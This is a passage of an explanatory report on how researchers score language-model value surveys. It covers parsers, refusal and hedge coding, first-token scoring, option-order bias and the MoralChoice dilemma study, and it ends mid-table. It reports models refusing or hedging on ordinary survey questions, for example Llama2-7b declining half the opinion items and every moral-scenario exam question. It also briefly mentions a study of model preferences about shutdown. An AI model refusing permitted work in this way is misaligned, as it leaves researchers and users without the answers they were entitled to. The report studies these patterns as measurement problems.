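# Response parsing, refusal coding and forced-choice formats in language model value surveys

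## How a model's answer becomes a survey score

A value survey of a language model is a set of questions, statements or dilemmas that researchers give the model in order to describe its values, opinions or preferences. A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train a base model on large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produces the chat models most people know. Many survey questions come from questionnaires written for people, such as the Pew Research Center's polls, the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a web quiz that places respondents on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. Researchers usually publish the result as a number, such as a share of agreement or a rank among models.

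A person filling in a questionnaire ticks a box, but a language model returns text that researchers have to convert into a score. They must decide which answers the prompt allows, how to turn the text into an answer, and what score to give a reply that contains no usable answer. Studies make these decisions differently, and a different choice can reverse the order of two models even on the same replies.

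### From statement to prompt

Each question, statement or dilemma in a survey is called an item. For example, "The rich are too highly taxed" is one of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. Researchers present each item to a model by inserting it into a prompt template, whose wording stays the same while the items change. The template in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) had up to four parts: a question asking for the model's opinion, the statement, the list of possible answers, and an instruction to choose one.

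The response format is the set of answers that the prompt allows. The Political Compass Test has four (strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree). This is a forced-choice format, which requires the model to pick a substantive option and offers no neutral answer or way to decline. A study can also add a forced-choice prompt, a sentence such as "you have to pick one" that presses the model to comply. Other formats add "equal" or "it depends", and the share of responses choosing these options is the neutrality rate. Researchers can also drop the list of options and collect open-ended answers in free text.

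Less visible choices, such as how the items are presented and how the options are ordered, also affect the score. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), whose *QSTN* is a software framework for running questionnaires on models, distinguish three ways of presenting the items: each in a fresh conversation, one after another in the same conversation, or all in a single prompt. When they simulated respondents to an American election survey with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the single prompt brought the simulated groups about 8% closer to the real ones than fresh conversations did. The order of the options can distort answers far more. In earlier work by members of the same team, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option over 20 times as often when it was listed last rather than first.

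### From prompt to reply

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the token probability. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. A setting called the sampling temperature governs the pick. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, then

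$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities apply unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, but by convention the software always picks the most likely token at that setting.

Suppose a model gives "Disagree" a probability of 60% and "Agree" 40% when it answers, and researchers repeat the prompt 50 times. At temperature 1, they should see around 20 agreements. At 0.5, the probability of "Disagree" rises to 69%, so they should see 15 or 16. At zero, they see none, and the data no longer show that "Agree" had a 40% probability. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero, while Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, ran eight models at temperature 1 and repeated each prompt five times.

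Some studies take a model's answer from its token probabilities instead of a written reply. In first-token scoring, researchers compare the probabilities of the option labels (such as A, B, C and D) as the first token of the output and record the most probable label as the answer. Kreutner and colleagues class this as a token-probability method. Their other two categories are restricted generation, in which instructions or software limit the model to the listed options, and open generation, in which the model writes freely and a later step classifies the text.

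Base models need special handling because they aren't trained to answer questions. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares survey experiments on people and models, ends its prompt for base models with "My response number is", so that a number is the natural continuation. Base models still returned unusable answers much more often than instruction-tuned ones.

### From reply to category

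Now suppose the researchers list the four options for the tax statement, add no forced-choice prompt, and get the following reply, which is invented but of a common type.

> As an AI, I don't have opinions. People who agree with this statement point out that high earners already pay a large share of income tax and that steep rates can discourage investment. People who disagree point to lightly taxed capital gains and to loopholes that only the wealthy can use. On balance, the second case looks somewhat stronger.

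Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies that contained no permitted answer. Of these, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, yet 63% went on to give arguments for both sides and 22% for one side. Only 6% were refusals to answer.

The parser assigns each response to an answer category. It can be a few lines of code, a trained classifier, or a judge model, which is a second language model that labels the first one's output. Three kinds of response can cause problems for the parser. A refusal declines to answer the item. A hedge engages with the item but takes no side, or takes one only with strong reservations. An invalid response is one that the parser cannot assign to a permitted answer, whether or not it is a refusal. The reply above opens like a refusal but reads as a hedge, and in a four-option format it is probably also invalid.

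How a model's answer is coded depends on the parser. For questions with listed options, Röttger and colleagues wrote a string-matching function that accepts, for instance, a reply naming exactly one option. For free-text replies, they had GPT-4 choose between "agree", "disagree" and "neither". They also note two earlier studies whose classifiers offered only "agree" and "disagree". Hung sorts every reply into valid, deflection, hedge, refusal, malformed or error before scoring anything. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, even if it discusses the topic at length.

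| Parser | Likely category for the reply above |
|---|---|
| Accept a reply that names exactly one option | Invalid, since both "agree" and "disagree" occur |
| Take the first option word in the text | Agree |
| Classifier with two categories, agree and disagree | Disagree, on the strength of the last sentence |
| Judge model with agree, disagree and neither | Neither, or disagree if the judge gives the last sentence enough weight |
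| Hung's six categories | Hedge |
| Timoneda's rule | Refusal, unless the last sentence counts as a position |
| First-token scoring | Whichever label had the highest probability, regardless of the text |

The parser in the second row is bad, but it is easy to write by accident because "disagree" contains "agree", so a careless search can count a disagreement as agreement. The other rows are all defensible, yet they variously code the same reply as disagreement, neutrality, refusal or error.

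Researchers can check a parser by hand. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with European survey respondents, checked 127 answers that were not a single number and found that its rule-based parser got 97.6% of them right. Most of the 127 were refusals or invalid answers, so the check tested the hard cases. Röttger and colleagues report 99% and 100% accuracy for their GPT-4 judge on two models, against 200 hand-labelled replies. But the prompt for those replies had asked for a clear stance, and only ten of the 200 were "neither", so the scores are weak evidence of how well the judge handles replies like the one above.

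The share of replies that can be scored varies widely between models. Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, using five prompt formats. GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a valid answer, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 63.3% of cases, refused in 18.4% and gave a malformed reply in 14.7%. The share also varied by format, from 92.3% valid answers when the models used a scale described in words to 71.9% when they had to state a rate of exchange between two outcomes.

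### From categories to a ranking

The coding rule either gives refusals, hedges and invalid responses a score or removes them. For example, suppose two models each give 100 responses to the tax statement. Model A agrees 30 times, disagrees 10 times, and refuses or hedges 60 times. Model B agrees 58 times, disagrees 32 times, and refuses or hedges 10 times.

| Coding rule | Model A | Model B | Higher agreement |
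|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the non-answers | 30/40 = 75% | 58/90 = 64.4% | A |
| Score them at the midpoint | (30 + 30)/100 = 60% | (58 + 5)/100 = 63% | B |
| Divide agreements by all responses | 30/100 = 30% | 58/100 = 58% | B |

No reply has changed between the rows. The three rules are versions of one formula. With $a$ agreements, $d$ disagreements and $n$ non-answers, and a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for each non-answer, the result is

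$$\frac{a + s\,n}{a + d + n}$$

which comes to $0.30 + 0.60s$ for A and $0.58 + 0.10s$ for B. The lines cross at $s = 0.56$. Anyone who gives a non-answer less than that ranks B first, and anyone who gives it more ranks A first. Dividing by all responses sets $s$ to zero, which treats a refusal exactly like a disagreement. Dropping the non-answers looks like the cautious course, but it amounts to setting $s$ at each model's own rate of agreement, 0.75 for A and 0.644 for B. In other words, it assumes that the 60 missing answers would have split the way the 40 given answers did.

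That assumption is hard to defend for a model that answers some questions and avoids others. A's agreement could in principle be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The 30% and the 58% are easier to interpret, because they are how often someone asking the question would see the model agree. The 75% covers only the responses in which A takes a side.

Some studies remove invalid answers, or whole models, before applying any coding rule. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, queried each model repeatedly until they had 50 valid answers to each question, so their data contain no refusals. They also tried GPT-4 but dropped it because valid answers were too hard to get. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asks models to estimate how voters rated the candidates in the 2024 US election, and its plots leave out any model whose replies did not parse into percentages.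 Claude 3 Haiku is excluded from the plot for Kamala Harris but not from the one for Donald Trump, so the two plots compare different sets of models.

Whether hedged replies count as refusals can change a finding just as much. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) measures how much more often Chinese-developed models refuse a political request when it concerns China. The difference is 18.4 percentage points when only open refusals count, and 32.3 points when hedged, partly helpful replies also count as non-compliance. A second effect in the same data, for requests about collective action, hardly changes. Hedged replies were far more common in Chinese than in English (22.0% of political answers versus 2.2%) and were mostly responses to requests about China, so counting only open refusals left them out where they were most common.

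The labels are then averaged, and the way this is done can also change the score. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests each model on 38 topics, with three conversations per topic, each with a different simulated user. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of the conversations. If a topic counts as refused only when all three conversations end in refusal, the same judge labels give a figure of 7.9%, or three topics out of 38. A majority vote over repeated calls has a similar effect on opinions, because a model that disagrees six times in ten is recorded as simply disagreeing. The models are ranked last, so the ranking depends on all of these earlier choices.

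### What pollsters knew, and where models differ

Survey researchers met these problems decades ago with human respondents. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews the classic experiments, which gave comparable groups different versions of a question. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of respondents gave an opinion, compared with 10% or fewer when there was an explicit "no opinion" option. On other topics, first asking "Do you have an opinion on...?" typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. But once the researchers dropped those answers, the split among the rest usually differed little between versions. Pollsters could therefore often drop "don't knows" without harm, though the same may not hold for models A and B.

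Researchers disagree about whether surveys should offer a "don't know" option at all. Some argue that it spares people with no opinion from inventing one. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, used nine experiments in three household surveys to test whether it instead lets people who do have an opinion avoid the effort of working it out, known as satisficing. Their results supported this suspicion, and many survey organisations stopped offering the option. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, note that the advice to omit it is based on older survey modes and argue that including it can have important effects.

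Middle options have a similar effect. In Presser and Schuman's experiments, an explicit middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points, and in another series by 15 to 49. The extra neutral answers came evenly from both sides in the first series, but not in two of three comparable experiments in the second. Open questions shift results even more. When respondents picked what they most wanted in a job from a card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Only 21.3% said something similar without the card, and nearly 60% of all open answers fitted none of its five options. Kalton and Schuman warn that such experiments usually cannot show which form is best, because there is no outside record to check an opinion against.

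Models share some human response biases. Kreutner and colleagues found that two thirds of the models they tested picked the middle category significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one. But when Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for five known human response effects, including those of adding a "don't know" option and removing the middle option, no model followed the human pattern on all five. Every model's answers also changed in response to typing errors that don't affect people's answers. People tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models leaned towards "No" in English. In its own tests, some models were biased towards yes and others towards no.

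In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, between 0.2% and 0.8% of people's answers were invalid, so almost any coding rule gives the same result. In Hung's data, Claude refused 18.4% of the time, so the result may depend on the coding rule.

More fundamentally, survey respondents and chat models refuse for different reasons. A respondent who says "don't know" may lack an opinion or may not want to make the effort. A chat model may decline because its developer trained it to. Timoneda points to the written rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models' behaviour, and to the system prompts, blocking classifiers and output filters that companies add after training. An outsider usually cannot tell which of these produced a given refusal. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking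 their question. All six systems agreed with the user's view on pineapple on pizza, so all of them could take a side. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused everyone, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. A pollster who codes "don't know" as missing assumes that the non-answer comes from the respondent, but in these conversations it depended on the company behind the model and on the user's stated politics.

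## Opinion polls scored by the first token and by the written answer

The Pew Research Center regularly polls a panel of about 10,000 Americans. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 15 of those polls into a test for language models called OpinionQA. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65. They used first-token scoring, so no model wrote out an answer. Many later studies copied this method, and some of the best evidence of its weaknesses comes from studies that gave models the same questions and let them finish their replies.

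### From option letters to an opinion

One Pew question asks how much people trust their spouse or partner to handle money responsibly. The options are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much", "not at all" and "Refused", which the prompt labels A to E. Suppose a model gives its possible first tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| First token | Probability | Share in the opinion score |
|---|---|---|
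| A (a great deal) | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| B (a fair amount) | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| C (not much) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| D (not at all) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| E (Refused) | 0.02 | left out |
| Any other token | 0.58 | left out |

The last column comes from renormalising, which means dividing each letter's probability by the total for the letters that count:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

Dividing the probability of A by the total for A through D gives 0.12/0.40 = 0.30. The prompt lists "Refused" as option E, but Santurkar and colleagues left it out of the opinion score because it has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". They calculated a separate refusal rate by dividing the probability of E by the total for all five letters, here 0.02/0.42, or 4.8%.

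They then measured how far the model's distribution is from that of a group of people, counting one unit for each step an answer has to move along the scale. If 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of people chose A to D, their cumulative shares differ from the model's by 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to a distance of 0.45. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 3, and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment of 0.85. The method also codes neutral answers by placing a final option such as "neither" at the middle of the scale.

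By this measure, most models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Base models came closest to moderate, lower-income, and Protestant or Catholic people. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Refusals seemed rare, with rates as low as 1–2% for the models trained on human feedback.

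But the calculation ignores 58% of the probability in the example. Some of that might belong to "I", as in "I don't have a spouse", which is a refusal that the probability of E doesn't include. Santurkar and colleagues checked how much probability the substantive options received and found an average of at least 30% for every model. They considered that reasonable, though most of the probability could still lie elsewhere.

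### What the models wrote

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how often a model's first token agrees with its written reply. They picked 414 OpinionQA questions that ask for views on public issues, because many of the others ask about the respondent's own life. They tested six models, which were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Mistral AI's Mistral 7b, and the same company's larger Mixtral 8x7b.

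Each question came with one of four instructions. The loosest was to select one of the listed options. The medium version added "only give a single letter", and the strict version required the model to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth showed an example of the format, with placeholder options and the line "Answer: C". The loosest and the example instructions came from OpinionQA. The researchers asked every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and always took the model's most likely output. Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, they included "Refused" with the other options when scoring the first token.

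For Llama2-7b-Chat, the first-token answer differed from the written one 66.2% of the time. The mismatch fell with model size, to 13.3% for the 70b version. The Mistral models generally had lower mismatch rates than Llama 2. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in five of the six models, but even an explicit order to start with a letter did not remove it. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but a considerable part remained when they were excluded. A model might open with "Sure!" or "Based on the information provided" and name its option a few words later.

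Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51.4% of the time, far above the 1–2% in the earlier study, while the 70b version refused less than 10% of the time. The scoring method can't account for the whole gap between the studies, because they tested different models and defined refusal differently. Wang and colleagues counted both choosing "Refused" from the list and refusing in prose. Their annotators even counted as a refusal what this report calls a hedge, a reply that gave both sides of whether men or women in high office make better role models and then advised caution.

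In the example format, which included "Answer: C" in the prompt, Llama2-70b's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction. Since the options were in a new order each time, C stood for different opinions, and a model answering on content would have spread its choices much more evenly. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", answers moved towards A and B. The written answers moved as well, but in the original test they were spread more evenly than the first-token ones. Example answers are common in exam-style tests, where they only show the format, but in an opinion survey they can influence which opinion the model gives.

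### The parser behind the comparison

Written answers need a parser, and a bad parser could by itself produce a mismatch between the first token and the written answer. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand, 414 from each of five models, and used a fifth of them to test several parsers.

| Parser | Accuracy, average of five models | Accuracy on Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| String matching (an option letter and a full stop) | 55% | 25% |
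| Mistral 7b as judge, no examples | 35% | 57% |
| Mistral 7b as judge, four examples | 72% | 65% |
| Mistral 7b fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% | 99% |

String matching got 72% of answers right on Llama2-13b but only 25% on Llama2-7b, probably because a refusal in prose has no option letter to find. A study that used it to compare the two models would have misread far more of Llama2-7b's answers. The judge model without examples did even worse on average, so using a language model does not guarantee a better parser. Fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples, raised accuracy to at least 96% with just 80 examples.

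The classifier's 99% accuracy was measured on only about 83 test replies per model, so a single error changes a model's score by more than a percentage point. All the labelled replies came from the medium instruction, and other instructions may produce replies that are harder to classify. Still, an error rate of around 1% cannot explain a 66% mismatch between the first token and the written answer.

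### Why the options' order matters

Wang and colleagues also checked whether an answer stayed the same when the options changed places. They measured this with entropy, which is zero if a model gives the same answer in all ten orders and rises as its answers spread out. Under the loosest instruction, the results were:

| Model | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 1.19 | 0.41 |
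| Llama2-13b | 1.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama2-70b | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7b v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The written answer was steadier than the first token in every model except Mixtral, where the first token was steadier, including under the medium and strict instructions. The two methods tied for Mistral 7b v0.1 under those two instructions.

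Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied why first-token answers depend on the order. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts about sex, income, health insurance and so on. Their measure of A-bias is how much more often a model picks the label "A" than it would if labels made no difference. For a question with $k$ options,

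$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where the probability of A is an average over the possible orders. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 80% when A means "male", and 60% when A means "female". The average is 70%, so the A-bias is 0.20. The model's answer is "male" 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other. The average, 60%, is the estimate adjusted for order, and anyone who used only the first order would have published 80%.

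All 43 models had substantial A-bias, including those trained to follow instructions, and small models had the most. When the researchers shuffled the letters and the positions separately, they found that models favoured particular letters more strongly than particular positions. They suspected that models favoured "A" because it often begins English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favoured "I". Using labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter bias somewhat. But the models then relied more on position, so changing the labels does not remove the need to average results over different answer orders.

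This helps explain the entropy results. If a model is about to write "Sure!", the option letters are all unlikely first tokens, and a general bias toward "A" can easily determine which letter ranks highest. By the time the model names an option in its written answer, it has often also written out that option's content. This mechanism is an inference from the two studies, which did not test it directly.

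However, a model that refuses in every order also has an entropy of zero. Llama2-7b refused half the time, so steady answers do not prove that a model has a steady opinion.

### A second test, with right answers

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Because these questions have correct answers, the researchers could also see which scoring method recovered more of them. They told Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b, Mistral 7b v0.2 and Google's Gemma 7b to answer with only a single letter.

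Gemma scored 30.2% by its first token and 50.8% by its written answer. It usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the answer letter came later. The Llama 2 models always began with a space. Reading a later token helped slightly, but the written answer remained steadier. Mistral scored nearly the same by both methods, 53.2% and 53.6%.

The pattern for reordering was similar. The entropy of Gemma's answers was 0.87 when scored by first token and 0.56 when scored by text, while Mistral's was 0.52 either way. The text had a larger advantage in models with more mismatch between the two scores, which ranged from 10.2% for Mistral to 56.8% for Gemma. The researchers also tried PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each label and removes it from the first-token probabilities. This correction can't recover an answer that the model gives later in its reply, and in the two models with a mismatch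 above 50%, the written answer still showed less bias than the corrected score.

Mistral's written answers were slightly less consistent than its first tokens when the questions contained typing errors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to refusals and replies that there was no correct answer, neither of which first-token scoring allowed. The same could explain Mixtral's results on opinions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

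The experiment closest to survey design added three options to each question: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". First-token answers from the Llama 2 and Gemma models changed on a large share of questions, up to nearly 70%, even after a majority vote over several option orders. At most 14.2% of a model's answers went to the new options, so most of the changes must have been between the original answers. Written answers changed much less. Adding a way to decline can therefore change the substantive results of a first-token survey for reasons that have little to do with declining.

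Llama2-7b refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "Moral Scenarios" subject. This consistent refusal gave its written answers a bias score of zero, the best possible. First-token scoring still assigned an answer to every question, so neither score is much use without the refusal rate.

### What this means for the OpinionQA findings

To address part of the problem, Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with other prompts and with the options in a different order, and they reported that their results held. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that the ranking of groups is stable but dispute the reason. When they averaged over the orders of the options, base models gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

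If a model divides its answers almost equally, it will look most like the group that is most evenly divided. The researchers reran the analysis on the Pew questions and found this pattern. The groups that base models had seemed to represent best (lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic people) gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent worst, gave the least evenly spread answers. Shuffling the options wouldn't expose this, because the model's answers would still be evenly divided.

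This is a strong objection to the finding about base models, but a weaker one to the liberal shift in OpenAI's models, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say "could be an artifact of systematic biases". They left OpenAI's models, where Santurkar and colleagues found the shift, out of the Pew rerun because of the cost. One of those models, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, far from an even split. The letter bias might still have pushed it towards one option, but finding out would require testing the model itself.

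### The case for probabilities

First-token scoring remained in use despite these criticisms partly because it takes little compute. One call to the model returns the probability of every option. For the earlier model that disagrees with a statement 60% of the time, 50 written replies would estimate that share with a standard error of about seven percentage points. Collecting 50 replies to each of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions would take 74,900 replies, compared with 1,498 calls for first-token scoring. First-token probabilities also contain no sampling noise, so other researchers with the same model and software should be able to reproduce them.

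*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), a study of logical consistency, used probabilities instead of repeated sampling for this reason. It compared the scores for "YES" and "NO" and ran four models on 204 examples in about 45 minutes on one graphics card. The paper acknowledges that this method ignores the probability of all other tokens.

First-token scoring loses little when a model almost always starts with an option letter, because the first-token probabilities are then very close to the shares that repeated sampling at temperature 1 would produce. When the letters receive only 40% of the probability, the renormalised score describes the 40% of replies that start with a letter and gives no indication of how the other 60% would have ended. The method suits base models better than chat models, since base models' text answers are often hard to interpret and they don't habitually open with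 "Sure!". Researchers have since compared the results of eight methods for generating closed answers with human survey data, which tests more directly which method to use.

### Newer models

Nearly all the mismatch figures above are for models from 2023, and the OpinionQA figures are for even older ones. Research from 2026 suggests that the problem can persist in a different form, although the mismatch fell steeply with size within the Llama 2 family, which gave reason to expect little of it today.

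Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed models a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with five permitted answers from 10 to 90. On one item, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, assigned practically all the probability to "A" and about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to the five numbers combined. Renormalising those five probabilities still produced a normal-looking forecast. When the researchers let the model write out its response, it answered the quoted question first and gave its forecast on the next line.

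Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at telling which questions a reader would get right, scoring 0.493 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scored the next token, the score rose to 0.615. In all nine models they tested on this prompt, the permitted answers typically held less than half of the probability before the change and more than half after it.

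An ordinary Pew question contains no competing instruction, so this failure is less likely there. The check is still useful for surveys because adding up the probability of the permitted options takes no extra calls or hand labelling. A low total is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the option probabilities are uninformative. In another test by Guo and colleagues, "True" and "False" together held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet the balance between them predicted fairly well whether the model's own answer was correct. They therefore recommend also reading what the model writes.

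They ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. A reasoning model normally writes out its working before its answer, so its first token is part of the working and is a poor predictor of the answer. One way around this is to insert an empty thinking section and score the token after it. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) does this when it uses first-token probabilities to detect boilerplate replies. The method needs only one call, but it measures the model without its reasoning, and users may get different answers.

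The alternative is to let the model reason and then score the answer, as *Counting on Thinking* (2026) does in a study of how models combine evidence. But those probabilities depend on the reasoning that came before. If $r$ is one possible piece of reasoning and $a$ an answer, the overall probability of the answer is

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

and a single run gives only one $P(a \mid r)$. A model might reason its way to "agree" in six runs out of ten and to "disagree" in the other four, and be 99% sure of its answer each time. Any one run would suggest that it has a firm opinion. Recovering the 60–40 split takes many runs, which removes the main advantage of first-token scoring over written answers.

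A further obstacle is that many companies let outsiders use a model only through an interface (an API) that returns limited information. When Santurkar and colleagues ran their study, OpenAI returned the 100 most likely tokens and AI21 Labs returned the top ten. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues received only five from OpenAI. For most questions, none of those five was an option letter until the researchers told the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to respond with a single letter. *Do Stop Me Now* reports a limit of 20 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

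Both survey studies gave each letter missing from the list the largest probability it could have had. This is a sensible upper limit for one letter, but it gives all missing letters the same value. If every letter is missing, renormalising produces an even split, which looks like the model has no preference when the data are missing.

Some services return no usable probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models and obtained probabilities for the options from Gemini 3 Flash and, on three of four datasets, from Qwen 3 235B. It got none from Kimi K2 Think or GPT-Oss-120B. Both models' weights are public, so the obstacle was presumably the hosting service, and a researcher with enough hardware could run the models locally instead. If a closed model returns no probabilities, researchers have to collect written answers, repeating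 the question often enough to see how the answers vary, and find a parser that can read them.

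## Moral dilemmas and the rules that turn text into choices

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) described their rule for interpreting written answers and the formulas that convert the results into probabilities, so a reader can see how a refusal affects the final score. In their survey, MoralChoice, they gave moral dilemmas to 28 models from seven companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

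### The dilemmas and the prompts

Each item describes a situation and two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity items one action is plainly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. In the 680 high-ambiguity items, both actions have something against them. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and the actions are "I refuse to assist in suicide" and "I assist in suicide". (The paper gives the total as 1,767 in places, but the two sets add up to 1,367.)

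The items are based on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity items, and the researchers kept those that a majority of three human annotators found clear-cut. For the ambiguous set, they wrote 100 dilemmas by hand and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 2,000 more in the same style, then removed duplicates and nonsense. Both models also took the survey.

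The researchers presented each item in three templates. "A/B" asks for a letter, "Repeat" asks the model to copy out the action it would take, and "Compare" asks whether it prefers the first action to the second, yes or no. They used each template with the actions in both orders, giving six question forms. At temperature 1, they collected ten replies per form for each ambiguous dilemma (60 in total) and five per form for each clear one (30 in total).

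"Compare" has a weakness that the other two lack. A "no" counts as choosing the second action, but a model with no preference could also truthfully say no. If it says no in both orders, each action is counted once, so the average is even but the two answers seem to contradict each other. Most models did give less certain answers under "Compare".

### From replies to a probability

The researchers wanted to estimate how likely a model is to choose action $a$ in dilemma $x$, however it words the choice:

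$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $c(a)$ is the set of all texts $s$ that express that choice, so "A", "(A)" and "I'd go with A" all count. Nobody can list every such text, and some companies don't return token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the sum from $M$ sampled replies to each question form $z$:

$$\hat p(a \mid z) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[g(s_i) = a]$$

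The function $g$ is the parser, and the bracket equals 1 when the parser assigns reply $s_i$ to action $a$ and 0 otherwise. The score for the dilemma, which they call the marginal action likelihood, is the plain average over the six forms:

$$\hat p(a) = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{z} \hat p(a \mid z)$$

The parser looks first for an exact match with the requested answer, then for a match with common variations that the researchers had seen in early tests, and finally for a match after stemming, which strips word endings. The dilemmas make loose matching risky, because "assist in suicide" is part of "refuse to assist in suicide". The appendix describes the steps without listing the accepted variations, so the paper alone doesn't show how the parser avoids confusing the two answers.

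An average of 50% can mean two different things. A model might choose each action half the time in every form, or it might always choose action 1 in three forms and always action 2 in the other three. To tell these apart, Scherrer and colleagues measured the consistency between forms:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_z \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

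where $\hat p_z$ is the split between the actions in one form and $\bar p$ the average split. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical. The first model has a consistency of 1. In the second, every form is one full bit away from the average, so its consistency is 0, and its answers depend entirely on the wording. The researchers called a model consistent if $C$ was above 0.6, and certain if the average entropy within forms was below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20.

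Most models chose the sensible action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude v1.3 and Google's text-bison-001, showed clear preferences even in the ambiguous cases. The researchers suspected that training on human preferences was the cause.

### What happens to the refusals

In early tests, some models replied that as AI assistants they could not make the decision. The researchers therefore added a forced-choice prompt that limited models to the permitted answers and told them not to start with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot", but some models still refused.

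The estimate above divides by all $M$ replies, but the paper's description of the processing gives a different rule. The researchers excluded invalid answers, and if a form had no valid answer at all, they set its probability to 0.5. With $v$ valid replies, of which $k_a$ chose action $a$, the score for a form is therefore

$$\hat p(a \mid z) = \begin{cases} k_a / v & \text{if } v > 0 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } v = 0 \end{cases}$$

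The paper doesn't mention refusals separately at this step, but a refusal matches neither action, so it presumably leaves the denominator too.

Suppose a model answers four of ten samples, all four for action 1, and refuses the other six.

| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by all ten replies | 40% | 0% | 60% |
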